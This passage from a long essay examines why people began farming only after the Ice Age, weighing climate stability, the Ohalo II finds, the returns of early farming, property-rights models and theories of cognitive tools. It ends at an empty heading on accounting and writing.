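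Chance is a poor explanation for this clustering. If each of the seven origins had been equally likely to fall at any time in the past 40,000 years, when people were already painting caves, all seven would fall within the last 12,000 years only about once in 4,600 times. But three of the seven are in the Americas, which people reached only late in the Ice Age, so their dates are little evidence about the earlier delay. The four in Africa and Asia would all fall within the last 12,000 years about once in 120 times. Counting from 300,000 years ago would make such clustering far less likely by chance, but that assumes the earliest *Homo sapiens* were as likely to farm as the cave painters.

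The calculation also treats every year alike, although population growth would make farming more likely to begin later. Some archaeologists have argued that slowly building population pressure forced people to farm. But Richerson and colleagues calculate that a population growing by 1 per cent a year would take only about 920 years to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of what simple farming could support, so the pressure should have come tens of thousands of years earlier.

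The starting dates for farming are also spread over more than 5,000 years. The Ice Age climate can explain why nobody in eastern North America farmed 20,000 years ago, but not why people there started so much later than people in the Middle East. That delay must have local causes, such as how easily the wild plants could be domesticated and how many neighbours there were to learn from.

A few Ice Age fields may well lie undiscovered on coasts now under the sea. An undiscovered farming society that lasted is much less likely, because in the Holocene such societies spread far inland and left plenty of remains. Rising seas drowned about 8 million square kilometres of land, an area the size of Australia, between 10,000 and 5000 BC, according to Mishra and Tol (2026) in *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution*. They estimate that this included only about 5 per cent of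 the land whose climate suited the earliest farming methods.

### The warm period 125,000 years ago

Like Renfrew, the biologist Nicholas Longrich objects that people did not start farming in earlier warm periods. In The Conversation, he lists three, about 125,000, 200,000 and 325,000 years ago, and concludes that climate cannot have been the only cause.

Richerson and colleagues gave two answers. One was that people 125,000 years ago probably lacked the minds or the culture to develop farming. The claim about minds looks weaker now than in 2001, given the evidence that brains had a modern structure by 160,000 years ago and that the capacity for language is at least 135,000 years old. The claim about culture is easier to defend, since there are few signs that people 125,000 years ago had the skills later foragers used to gather and process seeds.

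Their other answer was that the earlier warm periods may have been less stable. An ice core from Vostok in Antarctica shows that each of the last four warm periods before the Holocene began with a short, sharp peak of warmth, while the Holocene has stayed warm for more than 11,000 years. But the Vostok core does not record rapid changes well, and two Greenland cores give conflicting records of the most recent of those earlier periods. Some records from elsewhere suggest that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the Holocene has lasted. Carbon dioxide was also higher than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years.

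If those 10,000 years were stable, the climate would have allowed farming, but nobody took it up. Farming could still have been impossible in the cold periods, because a stable climate may be necessary for farming without being sufficient. Something else would have been missing 125,000 years ago, perhaps knowledge of plants or enough people in enough places. *Homo sapiens* then lived mainly in Africa, and even in the Holocene, people south of the Sahara began farming later than people in the Middle East. A warm period in which only Africans had the chance to farm could therefore easily have passed without anyone doing so.

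The tropics raise a similar difficulty, because parts of them were warm enough for crops even at the coldest point of the Ice Age (*Sediments from lake in Japan reveal stable climate*, 2021). Cold alone therefore cannot have prevented farming there, but highly variable rainfall and the low carbon dioxide found everywhere at the time still could have. However, researchers had few detailed climate records from the tropics in 2001, and Longrich thinks it unlikely that farming was impossible everywhere. He would be right if even one sheltered region had steady rain for the several thousand years that farming seems to take to develop.

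### Ohalo II

The most direct challenge comes from a camp on the shore of the Sea of Galilee, where people lived all year round about 23,000 years ago, at the coldest time of the last Ice Age. The lake rose soon after they left and buried the site in silt, which preserved its plant remains. *The Origin of Cultivation and Proto-Weeds, Long Before Neolithic Farming* (Snir, Nadel and colleagues, 2015) analyzes about 150,000 seeds and fruits from more than 140 species and concludes that the inhabitants had tried growing cereals on a small scale, some 11,000 years before farming began.

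Part of the evidence is how the cereal ears broke. When wild wheat or barley ripens, the ear falls apart and leaves smooth scars where the pieces separated. Domesticated ears stay whole until somebody threshes them, which leaves rough scars. Archaeologists usually treat more than 10 per cent rough scars as a sign of domestication. At Ohalo II, 36 per cent of 320 pieces of barley and 25 per cent of 148 pieces of wheat had rough scars. The excavators also found flint blades with the polish that comes from cutting cereal stems.

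The weeds are weaker evidence of cultivation than the scars. Thirteen species that now grow as weeds made up about a tenth of the seeds, and Snir and colleagues took them as a sign of disturbed or cultivated ground. But Weide and colleagues later surveyed wild cereals in the same region and found that the supposed weeds of early fields also grow in natural grassland. Their main criticism, that archaeologists often identify only the genus of a weed, applies less to Ohalo II, where the team usually identified the species.

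Snir and colleagues do not claim that the cereals were domesticated, and they found no evidence that cultivation continued afterwards. The climate hypothesis would predict a failed attempt, since Richerson and colleagues argued only that people could not come to depend on crops, not that they could not plant a few seeds. But no comparable plant remains survive from the sites that immediately followed, so nobody knows whether bad weather ended the experiment. The people may instead have moved or decided that cultivation was too much work.

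Ohalo II also raises the question of how long domestication takes. Snir and colleagues cite genetic arguments that cereals whose ears stay whole when ripe could become normal within a few dozen generations, so a few decades of stable climate might have been enough. In the Middle East, however, people seem to have grown wild cereals for up to a thousand years before such ears became common, according to Roe and Arranz-Otaegui's *Biogeography of crop progenitors and wild plant resources in the terminal Pleistocene* (2025). The slower pace helps the climate hypothesis, because a climate swing lasting a few centuries could then have interrupted domestication.

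Other brief attempts at farming would be hard to spot. *A new functional ecological model reveals the nature of early plant management* (2022) found that the region's first cultivators left the soil no more disturbed than it is in wild cereal stands, so they probably did not till it regularly. If Ice Age people did the same, their plots would have looked much like natural grassland.

### The loss of large game

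Longrich prefers the explanation that people farmed because they had run out of large animals to hunt. Mammoths, giant deer and horses provided more food for a day's work than rabbits, but they bred slowly, and people killed them faster than they could recover. Once the large animals had gone, people had to gather plants and eventually grow them. Longrich points to New Zealand, where Polynesian farmers found large flightless birds and mostly gave up farming to hunt them.

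New Zealand is good evidence that plentiful game can make farming unattractive. Dates from elsewhere fit this explanation less well. By Longrich's own account, Australia lost its giant kangaroos and wombats about 46,000 years ago, yet Aboriginal Australians never took up farming. The people of Ohalo II were already eating fish, birds and wild cereals 23,000 years ago, so they had turned to smaller food long before anyone farmed for a living.

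The loss of game works better as an addition to the climate hypothesis than as a replacement for it. Losing game gave people a reason to look for other food, and the competitive ratchet would have made large animals scarcer still. Neither explains why people who lost their game during the Ice Age did not farm until the Holocene, but an unstable climate might.

### Newer tests of the climate hypothesis

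In 2001 few climate records were detailed enough to separate the effects of warmth from those of stability. Lake Suigetsu in Japan, where mud settles in yearly layers, has since provided one. *The spatio-temporal structure of the Lateglacial to early Holocene transition* (Nakagawa, Tarasov and colleagues, 2021) uses pollen from those layers to reconstruct the climate between about 16,000 and 8000 BC. The climate became warm around 13,000 BC but kept swinging widely for another thousand years. The researchers argue that people began to settle and to experiment with crops only when the swings stopped.

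That order of events suggests that stability mattered more than warmth. However, the lake is thousands of kilometres from the Levant, and the earliest known domesticated cereals date from about 2,000 years after the swings ended. The timing therefore fits the first villages better than it fits farming.

Roe and Arranz-Otaegui challenge the idea that the new climate was better for plants. They modelled where 65 species found at early farming sites in the region could have grown, based on the climates in which each grows today. On average, the suitable area shrank by about a quarter between the end of the Ice Age and the early Holocene, which suggests that many of these plants were well adapted to cold, dry conditions. The models did not reliably predict which species archaeologists would find at a given site. A plant can also grow over a wide area and still yield little in each field, so low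 carbon dioxide could still have reduced harvests. But the result makes a general shortage of useful wild plants a less likely reason for the delay.

Mishra and Tol tested several explanations at once. They divided the world into about a thousand squares and the past into 500-year periods, and looked for conditions that made people in a square more likely to invent farming. People in wetter squares were somewhat more likely to invent it in the analyses that included the Ice Age, which fits the idea that drought was an obstacle. There was also weak evidence that denser populations were more likely to invent it. The main theory they tested was that stronger seasons led people to store food and settle down. The results supported this theory for the spread of farming, but the effect of seasons on its invention was no longer significant under a stricter test suited to so few cases.

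No statistical method can separate these causes well with only seven or eight inventions to explain. The study does not test the central claim of Richerson and colleagues, because it averages the climate over periods of about 30 years, which removes the swings from one decade to the next. It also omits carbon dioxide.

Mishra and Tol's figures on the later spread of farming are more informative. In 9000 BC people farmed only where the average temperature was between 9 and 18°C and between 0.2 and 0.8 metres of rain fell each year. A swing of 8°C, like those off California, could have moved almost any of these places out of that temperature range. By the time of Christ, the area with a climate farmers could use had grown from 5 million to 125 million square kilometres, and Mishra and Tol attribute essentially all of the increase to better methods. Farmers learned to cope with harsh climates,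 but they had 9,000 years of fairly steady climate in which to do so.

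## Why people who could farm often did not

A steadier climate allowed people to farm, but few groups took it up without learning it from others. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, estimate that there were tens of thousands of largely independent groups at the end of the Ice Age, and that perhaps a dozen at most did so. Ignorance probably doesn't explain why so few did. Foragers depend on knowing how plants and animals live, and the archaeologist Kent Flannery, who pioneered the study of early farming, knew of no people unaware that plants grow from seeds. The other groups may have known enough to farm but had no good reason to.

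### What an hour of farming returned

The simplest reason to farm would be that it produced more food for the same work. The economist Samuel Bowles tested this in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011). Nobody recorded how long the first farmers worked, so he used figures from more recent times for five foraging populations and for farmers who grew 15 cereal crops with hand tools.

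He counted all the work that went into a meal. For farmers, this included husking and grinding, which sometimes took half their time or more, and growing grain that they kept for seed or lost in storage. He then divided the calories people could eat by the total hours. He also adjusted the results for the months that farmers wait between working and eating, and for risk, because a failed harvest hurts people who depend on one or two crops more than people who eat many wild foods.

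| Comparison | Crops (kcal per hour) | Wild food (kcal per hour) | Crops as a share of wild food |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1,041 | 1,662 | 63% |
| A forager deciding whether to plant a little | 954 | 1,628 | 59% |
| A group living mainly by farming | 951 | 1,628 | 58% |

Most of the likely errors make farming look better than it was. Recent farmers had metal tools and crops that people had improved for thousands of years. Only 46 per cent of a harvest of wild einkorn, an early kind of wheat, is edible, compared with 76 per cent for the modern crop. Recent foragers mostly lived on land that farmers did not want. But the first farmers had more land to choose from, so Bowles raised all the crop figures by about 8 per cent.

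But five foraging populations are a small sample, and their returns varied widely. The probability that chance alone would produce the unadjusted difference was below 0.5 per cent in one statistical test and almost 8 per cent in another. The figures are good evidence that early farming had no large advantage over foraging, but weaker evidence that it was worse.

The botanist Jack Harlan reached a similar view after harvesting wild einkorn in Turkey with a flint sickle. He wrote that farming is "not so attractive that gatherers are likely to take it up on sight".

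Even where farming returns less on average than foraging, a small garden can be worth planting. A forager who spends a few hours on it gives up only the least rewarding wild food, perhaps a tiny seed that takes all day to collect, and the garden may well return more. As the garden grows, the forager has to give up better wild foods and plant land that is farther away or has poorer soil, so foraging becomes the better use of time. Bowles's figures are therefore compatible with a little gardening almost anywhere, but they make full-time farming hard to explain.

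### The health of early farmers

Skeletons also suggest that farming did not easily improve people's lives. In many regions the first farmers were shorter than the foragers before them and had more joint disease, perhaps because they ate less and worked harder. Bowles warned in New Scientist (2011) against reading too much into this, because living close to other people and to animals could have made farmers ill even if their fields produced plenty.

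When a child stops growing for a time, often from hunger, the bones can keep a mark called a growth arrest line. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), the economist Andrea Matranga reports that early farmers' skeletons lack these lines. This suggests that although early farmers ate less on average, they gained from farming because they seldom went through a hungry season.

Competition could have spread farming even if farmers were in poor health. Families who stay in one place can raise more children because they don't have to carry them from camp to camp, so farmers could come to outnumber foragers even though each farmer lived less well. But this doesn't explain why the first farmers began.

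### Population pressure

People who knew how to farm may have started only when wild food ran short. The economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that people farm more intensively as their numbers grow, and the archaeologist Mark Cohen applied the idea to the beginning of farming in 1977. *Spread of the cycles*, a paper on how people have transformed the planet, describes the mechanism. As foragers become more numerous, each extra hour of hunting or gathering brings in less food, but an extra hour of farming brings in about as much as the last, as long as there is spare land to plant. At some population density, people get more food by farming a little than by foraging all the time. If the population later falls, they may go back to foraging, as some did.

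Farming needed far less land than foraging, but saving land is only useful when land is scarce, and the few million people alive at the end of the Ice Age had plenty. A hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed, while foragers used about 60 square kilometres for every five people, or 6,000 times as much land.

The timing is also wrong, because population growth came after farming. The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and his colleagues used the ages of people in ancient burials to estimate whether populations were growing. Bowles and Choi report that the team found populations were stable or falling for almost 800 years before the first farming in the Levant, and that the declines before farming in Europe and North America lasted even longer. Food could still have been scarce if the supply fell faster than the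 population, but conditions for plants were generally improving at the time.

Crowding might also have mattered for a social reason. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* proposes that larger groups of foragers quarrel more over who gets what, and that growing crops can ease these quarrels even if it produces no more food per hour of work than foraging. If so, groups must still have grown before they farmed, but a group can grow even while the total population shrinks if scattered bands move in together.

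### Storage and sharper seasons

Matranga thinks that people settled down to avoid hungry seasons and that farming followed. In his model, a band can use a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley provides nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, so γ is the extra winter food the band gets by moving. A band that moves eats what is in season. A band that stays on the hill can store its summer surplus and eat one unit in each month, but it loses the valley's food.

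Matranga assumes that extra food matters more to people who are hungry. In his formula, the band therefore prefers the plan that gives the larger number when one month's meals are multiplied by the other's.

| Climate | If the band moves (July, December) | Product if it moves | Product if it stays and stores | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild seasons (σ = 0.2) | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Move |
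| Sharp seasons (σ = 0.8) | 1.8, 0.4 | 0.72 | 1.00 | Stay and store |

The moving band eats 2.2 units in total in either climate, and the settled band eats 2.0. Sharper seasons therefore lead people to accept less food in exchange for a steadier supply, which fits the evidence from skeletons. Once they live beside a granary all year, they can easily start planting near it.

Seasons became sharper as the tilt of the Earth's axis and the shape of its orbit slowly changed. By 12,000 years ago, sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere varied more between summer and winter than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Milder seasons could explain why people did not farm in the Ice Age tropics, even though it was warm enough there. This explanation works less well for the warm period 125,000 years ago, when the orbit also produced strong seasons.

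To test the theory, Matranga divided the world's land into 1,024 squares and kept the 587 that were warm and wet enough for farming. He took their past climates from a computer simulation and compared them with the dates when people there adopted farming. An extra 8°C difference between summer and winter was associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier, after he allowed for average climate, latitude and some other differences. A similarly large increase in the seasonality of rainfall was associated with farming starting about 500 years earlier. When he compared only squares in the same neighbourhood, the effects were smaller, and rainfall mattered rather than temperature. Many squares also share a single date for their whole country, so the test has far fewer than 587 independent cases.

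These dates mostly record when people learned farming from others. To explain how farming was invented, Matranga examined the archaeology of seven places where it began independently. He made four predictions for each: seasons grew sharper before farming, people settled before farming, they stored food intensively only after settling, and they stored it before farming. The evidence confirmed 22 of the 28 predictions. Seasons grew sharper before farming in all seven places, but people in Mexico grew some crops before they settled or stored much food, and people in eastern North America grew crops before they settled. Matranga notes that a short settled phase is easy to miss. Still, his explanation works best for the Middle East, north China and the southern edge of the Sahara, and Mishra and Tol, using a stricter test, found no significant effect of seasons on the invention of farming.

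Whether people store food also depends on who may eat it. Bowles and Choi (2018), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origin of Private Property*, quote the anthropologist Robert Bettinger, who argues that Native Californians could begin to store food only after they agreed that it belonged to a person or family. In a group that shares everything, a family that fills a granary must share the food with people who did not help fill it.

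### Why a lone farmer loses the harvest

About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, came across cultivated rice and planted some in their group's territory. When it ripened, other Batek harvested it. By custom, anyone who got a large amount of food had to share it with the whole group, so the two men gave up farming.

Sharing works well for mobile foragers. A hunter who kills a large animal cannot eat it all before it rots, and next week someone else may make the kill. *The economics of early inequality* lists this kind of insurance among the reasons such groups share. But a farmer has to clear ground, save seed, plant, weed and wait months for a crop. If everyone shares the harvest, the farmer does all of this and gets only a small part of the food.

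Bowles and Choi modeled this as a game between pairs of people. Sharers divide all food equally and fight anyone who refuses to. Owners keep what they produce and usually leave other people's food alone, but they sometimes dispute who owns what. Disputes are more common over wild food than over a field with an obvious owner, because a wounded deer may cross several hunters' paths.

This example of the game uses invented numbers. A forager brings home 10 units of food. A farmer harvests 12 but has already used 4 on seed and preparation, so farming is less productive. Each side wins half of all fights, and the loser gives up the food and suffers an injury equivalent to losing 20 units. Owners dispute 40 per cent of foraged food and 10 per cent of crops. The table shows the average value people get from food they produced themselves.

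| Behaviour | Forager | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, in a group of sharers | 5 | 2 |
| Refuses to share, in a group of sharers | −5 | −8 |
| Keeps the food, in a group of owners | 4 | 6.4 |

The lone farmer among sharers gives away 6 of the 12 units and has already spent 4, which leaves 2. The farmer does even worse by guarding the crop, because the neighbours fight for it. In a group of owners, the farmer does better than the forager despite producing less, because fewer people dispute the crop. With these numbers, farming becomes the better choice once about 56 per cent of the group are owners.

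The group first has to get that far, and a person who starts claiming ownership among sharers gets into fights. Bowles and Choi's equations give the share of owners needed before owning pays better than sharing:

**Share of owners needed = [v(1 − m) + c(1 + m)] ÷ 2c**

Here v is the value of the food, c is the harm from losing a fight, and m is the chance that an owner disputes someone else's claim. For the foragers in the example, the answer is 85 per cent, or 11 people in a group of 12. Few people would want to be the first owner. Farming makes ownership easier because who owns a crop is less open to dispute, and ownership makes farming worthwhile. A group with neither has little reason to adopt just one.

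A steadier climate could weaken this trap by letting people settle. Houses, food stores and fishing gear are easier to claim than roaming animals, so m falls. If it falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the share of owners needed falls from 85 to 80 per cent. That is still 10 people out of 12, so the change is unlikely in any one group, but it might happen somewhere among many groups over thousands of years.

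In the game, a forager in a group of sharers ends up with 10 units, half from their own food and half from a partner's, while each person in a group of farming owners ends up with about 6. Farming reduces conflict compared with owning wild food, but not compared with sharing it. Once everyone is a farming owner, nobody can do better by changing alone, so a group can remain stuck in the poorer way of life.

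### What the simulations found

In 2013 Bowles and Choi simulated 1,000 sets of groups whose members could change both how they got food and how they divided it. They based the climate on a Greenland ice core. Farming with private property took over in only 31 of the 1,000 sets, at about the time it appears in the archaeological record. Yirka (2013) reports in *Simulations show early farming might have caught on* that farming developed only in communities that had established property rights.

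Independent farming was rare in the model, as it was in reality, which counts in the model's favour. The timing is weaker evidence, because the modellers supplied the change in climate themselves. They also had to guess many of the other numbers, so Elizabeth Gallagher, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas rebuilt the model and ran it a million times with different values. Packham (2015) reports in *Analyzing the parameters that made societies likely to adopt agriculture* that farming was most likely in small groups with property rights whose members seldom experimented with new behaviour. Farming did not have to be more productive than foraging for people to adopt it. When people experimented often, the proportion of farmers settled at about half, because everyone kept switching between farming and foraging.

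So the new institution could appear if a few people experimented, but it would last only if most people conformed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?*, Thomas called changing how you get food "a very risky thing to do", which would give most people a good reason not to experiment.

In 2013, Bowles and Choi thought farming and property had developed together, but by 2019 they thought property usually came first, among foragers who had settled beside unusually rich supplies of wild food. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, for example, people fished with nets and floats that individuals or families probably owned, and later grew beans and avocados. If property came first, the puzzle is easier to solve, because a group that already respects ownership of nets can extend the rule to crops. But archaeologists can't observe property rights directly,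 so the ownership of the nets is an inference, as is much of the other evidence from before writing.

California is a difficult case for the theory linking farming to property rights. Yirka reports that in 2013 the two economists suspected farming had not begun there because property rights had not developed. Their 2019 paper describes Californians as having well-established rights to stores, boats and bead money, and suggests that foraging in places like this was too good to give up. If so, property rights alone are not enough to produce farming. The 2019 model also allows for false starts, property without farming, and two routes to full farming, so it can fit almost any history after the fact.

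Bowles and Choi also admit that chance departures from custom would probably be too rare to change a village of a hundred families. They suggest that villagers may have discussed and agreed on new rules, perhaps in the large communal buildings at some early sites. Yet in their game, villagers who compared the outcomes would choose to keep sharing, unless settled life had already made sharing harder to maintain.

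There is no sign of a ruler powerful enough to have forced people to farm. In the Middle East, domesticated crops appeared about 6,000 years before the first state.

### Crops that changed too slowly to plan

People can domesticate a crop in a few decades, but the archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller and his colleagues have argued from ancient plant remains that it usually took far longer. Bowles cites evidence that domesticating rice in China took as long as 5,000 years, or about 200 generations. If people had farmed because they foresaw what it would bring, they might have bred better crops within decades.

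*Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* finds that foragers sometimes cut cereal stems with sickles, but that this was a small part of their varied plant gathering. People in the Middle East later grew wild cereals for centuries before domesticated ones became common. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* lists a gradual increase in grain size among the evidence for this.

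*The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* argues that such a long process was probably a series of small steps, each of which gave people slightly more control over their food. Each step had to be worth taking for its own sake, since nobody plants a field to benefit descendants 200 generations later. Gallagher's team also wrote in The Conversation that food security and complex societies took time to develop, and that the first farmers could not have foreseen them. The slow pace does not show that people could not plan, because someone who wanted only a reserve of barley for a bad year had no reason to breed a better plant.

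### People who farmed a little, or stopped

Many societies never fully chose between foraging and farming. The economists Bowles and Choi use data on 870 small societies, mostly from around the middle of the twentieth century. About 54 per cent of these got between 15 and 85 per cent of their food from farming or herding. About 23 per cent got 15 per cent or less, and another 23 per cent got at least 85 per cent. Bowles and Choi instead stress the clusters at either end, which fit their theory that a half-way position is unstable. *Let's go fishing* criticises the older habit of treating mixed economies as brief stages on the way to farming.

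Others tried farming or herding and stopped. People in the Libyan Sahara kept wild Barbary sheep for a while, and some of the first villagers in the Levant may have grown cereals before going back to wild food. The planting at Ohalo II may be an earlier example. Bowles and Choi see all three as false starts, in which a few people began to produce food but the rules about sharing did not change. A worsening climate could explain the Levantine case just as well.

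The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow draw a bolder conclusion from cases like these in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argue that people dabbled in farming for thousands of years without committing to it, and that some Californians knew about crops and deliberately rejected them. This usefully corrects the idea that foragers would have farmed if only someone had taught them. But it is very hard to tell from plant remains whether people refused to farm, failed at it, or had no need of it. The two Batek men chose to farm, but their neighbours' customs prevented them. Free choice also cannot explain why lasting farming began on several continents only after the Ice Age.

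The Batek rice would have left almost nothing for an archaeologist to find. If people in the Ice Age made similar attempts, or understood planting but never bothered, the ground would look the same as if they had been unable to farm. The lack of early fields is therefore poor evidence that people then were unable to farm.

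## How settled life, writing and earlier inventions extended thought

People with modern brains and good reasons to invent may have lacked the mental tools to do so. Much of what we call intelligence consists of things people learn or look up, such as number words, units of measurement, diagrams, written notes, and methods that others worked out long ago. Ice Age people had very few of these. If such tools matter enough, people with our cognitive capacity could have remained much worse than us at solving problems until they had accumulated them.

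### What schooling does to reasoning

The best evidence that training matters this much comes from living people. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave logic problems to villagers in Uzbekistan. He told them that in the Far North, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, and asked what colour the bears there were. Many of those who could not read refused to answer, because they had never been there. Those with a little schooling mostly answered without difficulty.

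Luria thought that schooling and new kinds of work had changed how people reasoned. But it is reasonable to refuse to talk about bears you have never seen. In 2005 the psychologists Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave similar problems to Brazilian adults with little or no schooling, who did better when the problem was set on a distant planet. Being told to imagine another planet can't give anyone a new mental capacity, so these adults must already have been able to reason this way. School seems to have taught the villagers in Luria's study who attended it the habit of accepting a premise for the sake of argument.

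Reading and schooling usually go together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects thinking. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found an exception among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it from friends and relatives. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that people who could read only this script did no better on most general tests of reasoning than people who could not read. They did better at tasks that resembled letter-writing, such as explaining a game to somebody who could not see it. People who had been to school were better at explaining their reasoning. Literacy by itself therefore seems to improve particular skills more than reasoning in general.

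Schooling also raises scores on intelligence tests. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. Able children tend to stay at school longer, so their analysis included only studies that tried to allow for this, for example by comparing people who were at school before and after the school-leaving age changed. Average scores in many industrial countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

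Some of these gains may reflect familiarity with abstract puzzles more than better thinking. Either way, an Ice Age adult could do badly on a modern test without having a worse brain than ours. The same evidence makes it unlikely that writing quickly made everyone who used it a better thinker.

### Renfrew's answer to his own paradox

Renfrew (2001) makes a similar distinction between ability and training when he tries to solve the sapient paradox. In *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies*, he compares the brain to hardware and learned patterns of thought to software. In his view, the most important new software came after people settled down.

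People who move camp every few weeks can keep only what they can carry, but a settled family can own a heavy grindstone, a food store, an oven and fragile clay pots. Renfrew argues that handling such things gave people ideas they could not have had in advance. Property, for instance, existed in practice before any law defined it, because those who built a house went on living in it and those who filled a store expected to eat from it.

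Weight is Renfrew's clearest example. He argues that nobody could have named a unit of weight before people had weighed things. Anyone who lifts stones knows that some are heavier than others, but it takes more experience to think of weight as a quantity that different materials share. In an interview for Web of Stories, Renfrew explained that a small, dense stone can weigh as much as a larger one of another kind. People who have noticed this can choose one stone as a standard, weigh other things against it, and agree that a certain weight of gold is worth a certain amount of grain. Gold has then become a commodity, because any gold of good quality can be used in the exchange.

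Renfrew borrows the term "institutional facts" from the philosopher John Searle for things that are true only because a community accepts them, such as the rules of chess or the value of money. Searle thought of these mainly as matters of language. Renfrew replies that early money depended on objects people already valued. At Varna in Bulgaria, in the fifth millennium BC, mourners buried some of their dead with large amounts of gold, and with copper that seems to have been mainly for display. Copper was not much more useful than stone until smiths learned to mix it with tin, so the wish to show off may have sustained metalworking for a very long time before then.

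The archaeologist Ian Hodder led a project to test ideas like these at Çatalhöyük. *Consciousness and creativity at the dawn of settled life* criticizes scholars for linking settled life to changes in thinking without checking whether the two occurred together. The team looked for signs that people had become more creative, more conscious or more aware of themselves as individuals. In *Consciousness, Creativity, and Self at the Dawn of Settled Life*, Hodder reports that the expected changes did not appear. He describes change in this period as slow and varied, with little evidence of an "internal cognitive revolution".

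This result weakens the idea of a sudden awakening more than it weakens Renfrew's account, which does not require any change inside the brain. But it also counts against the broader claim that settling down transformed the mind. Some of the concepts Renfrew describes may also be older than villages. He grants that Ice Age people carried marine shells over long distances to wear as ornaments, which suggests that they already valued some materials highly. The absence of stone weights shows only that people had no standard units, and perhaps that they had little to weigh.

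The larger problem is that Renfrew explains what happened after people settled but not why they settled so late. People could settle without farming, since Native Americans on the north-west coast lived in permanent villages and ate wild food. Renfrew's account still needs another cause, such as the steadier climate, to explain the timing. It better explains why change sped up once people had settled.

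### Memory outside the brain

The psychologist Merlin Donald put more emphasis on records. His *Précis of Origins of the modern mind* describes three major transitions in human thinking over the past two million years. In his account, people first learned to communicate by mime and gesture, then developed speech, and much later began to store memories outside their bodies. Donald calls this last step "external symbolic storage", which includes pictures, tallies, maps and writing.

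Multiplication shows how external storage helps people think. To work out 47 × 86 in your head, you have to find 47 × 6, which is 282, and remember it while you work out 47 × 80, which is 3,760. Then you add the two to get 4,042. Many people forget the 282 before they reach the end. With a pencil, each step takes the same intelligence, but they no longer have to hold everything in mind at once. They can also check the working or have someone else check it. A star catalogue or a set of accounts helps in the same way on a much larger scale, by letting people find patterns in more information than anyone could remember accurately.

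Such routines can make people look cleverer than they are. According to *The sapient paradox*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins suspects that Kanzi, a bonobo famous for using symbols, did not really understand them, and that his keepers' routines drew his attention to the right cues. Donald is not convinced, because Kanzi did much more than ordinary laboratory apes could. But Donald accepts that many people may add and subtract in much the same way, by following a routine.

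Donald also suggests that people accumulated mental tools gradually until they reached a tipping point. That would fit the long wait and the later acceleration, but he does not say which tools were needed or how many, so the idea is hard to test. Renfrew thinks Donald's explanation relies too much on writing. In western Asia, people lived in settled communities and used buildings, ornaments and other objects as symbols for at least 5,000 years before anyone wrote.

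The psychologist Julian Jaynes went much further in 1976, arguing that until about 3,000 years ago people lacked the kind of inner life we have and obeyed voices in their heads, which they took for gods. His evidence included the *Iliad*, whose heroes seldom deliberate and often act because a god tells them to. The philosopher Ned Block objected that Jaynes had confused having this kind of mind with having a concept of it. A poet may introspect without having a word for it. Jaynes's date is also far too late to explain why farming or writing took so long to appear.

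### Rows of signs from 40,000 years ago

Marked objects from caves in south-western Germany bear on when people began to store symbols. Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026), in *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, studied 260 objects from these caves, where people lived between 43,000 and 34,000 years ago. The objects include ivory figurines, flutes, ornaments and tools, and carry more than 3,000 deliberate marks, such as notches, dots, lines and crosses.

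The two researchers did not try to read the marks. They measured how varied and how predictable each row was, partly by calculating its entropy:

**Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p**

Here p is each kind of sign's share of the row, and the sum covers every kind. A row that repeats a single sign has an entropy of 0, because the next sign is always predictable. One of the German objects carries two crosses and twelve notches in three groups. If the two gaps between the groups also count as signs, its entropy is 1.06 bits per sign, compared with 3.29 for a short Basque sentence.

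Bentz and Dutkiewicz compared the rows with modern writing in many languages and with proto-cuneiform, the signs that officials in Mesopotamia pressed into clay from about 3500 BC. Their computer programs could almost always tell the German rows from modern writing. But the programs were generally no better at telling the rows from the earliest proto-cuneiform than if they had always guessed the more common of the two. This surprised the researchers, who had expected proto-cuneiform to be closer to modern writing, according to Saarland University's *Signs on Stone Age objects* (2026).

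The carvers also followed customs about where to put signs. They put crosses on horses, mammoths and tools but never on human figures, and dots on human figures and lions but never on tools. Figurines carried about 15 per cent more information per sign than tools.

In July 2026 Richard Sproat and Rafael Núñez summarised a critique they had written with five colleagues. In *"Symbolic precursors to writing"*, they point out that the study never compared the marks with ordinary decoration. Sproat had earlier found that the painted stars on barns in Pennsylvania can look like a system of signs on many statistical measures. The critics also doubt how the study classified the marks. Researchers who sorted them independently agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, but after allowing for chance their agreement was only 0.29 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

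Another objection is that the German and earliest proto-cuneiform rows could look alike because they are short, whatever they meant. The German rows have a median of eight signs and the proto-cuneiform rows seven, which leaves little room for variety. Bentz and Dutkiewicz had reported that length had only a small to moderate influence on their measures, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

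The carvers put crosses on some subjects and dots on others, and this pattern does not depend on any of these statistics. It is good evidence that they shared customs about marking things, but those customs could be decorative. Some of the dots on lions may imitate the animals' coats. The study therefore supports the view that people 40,000 years ago could make and use conventional signs, but nobody has shown that these signs recorded anything.

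### How accounting became writing

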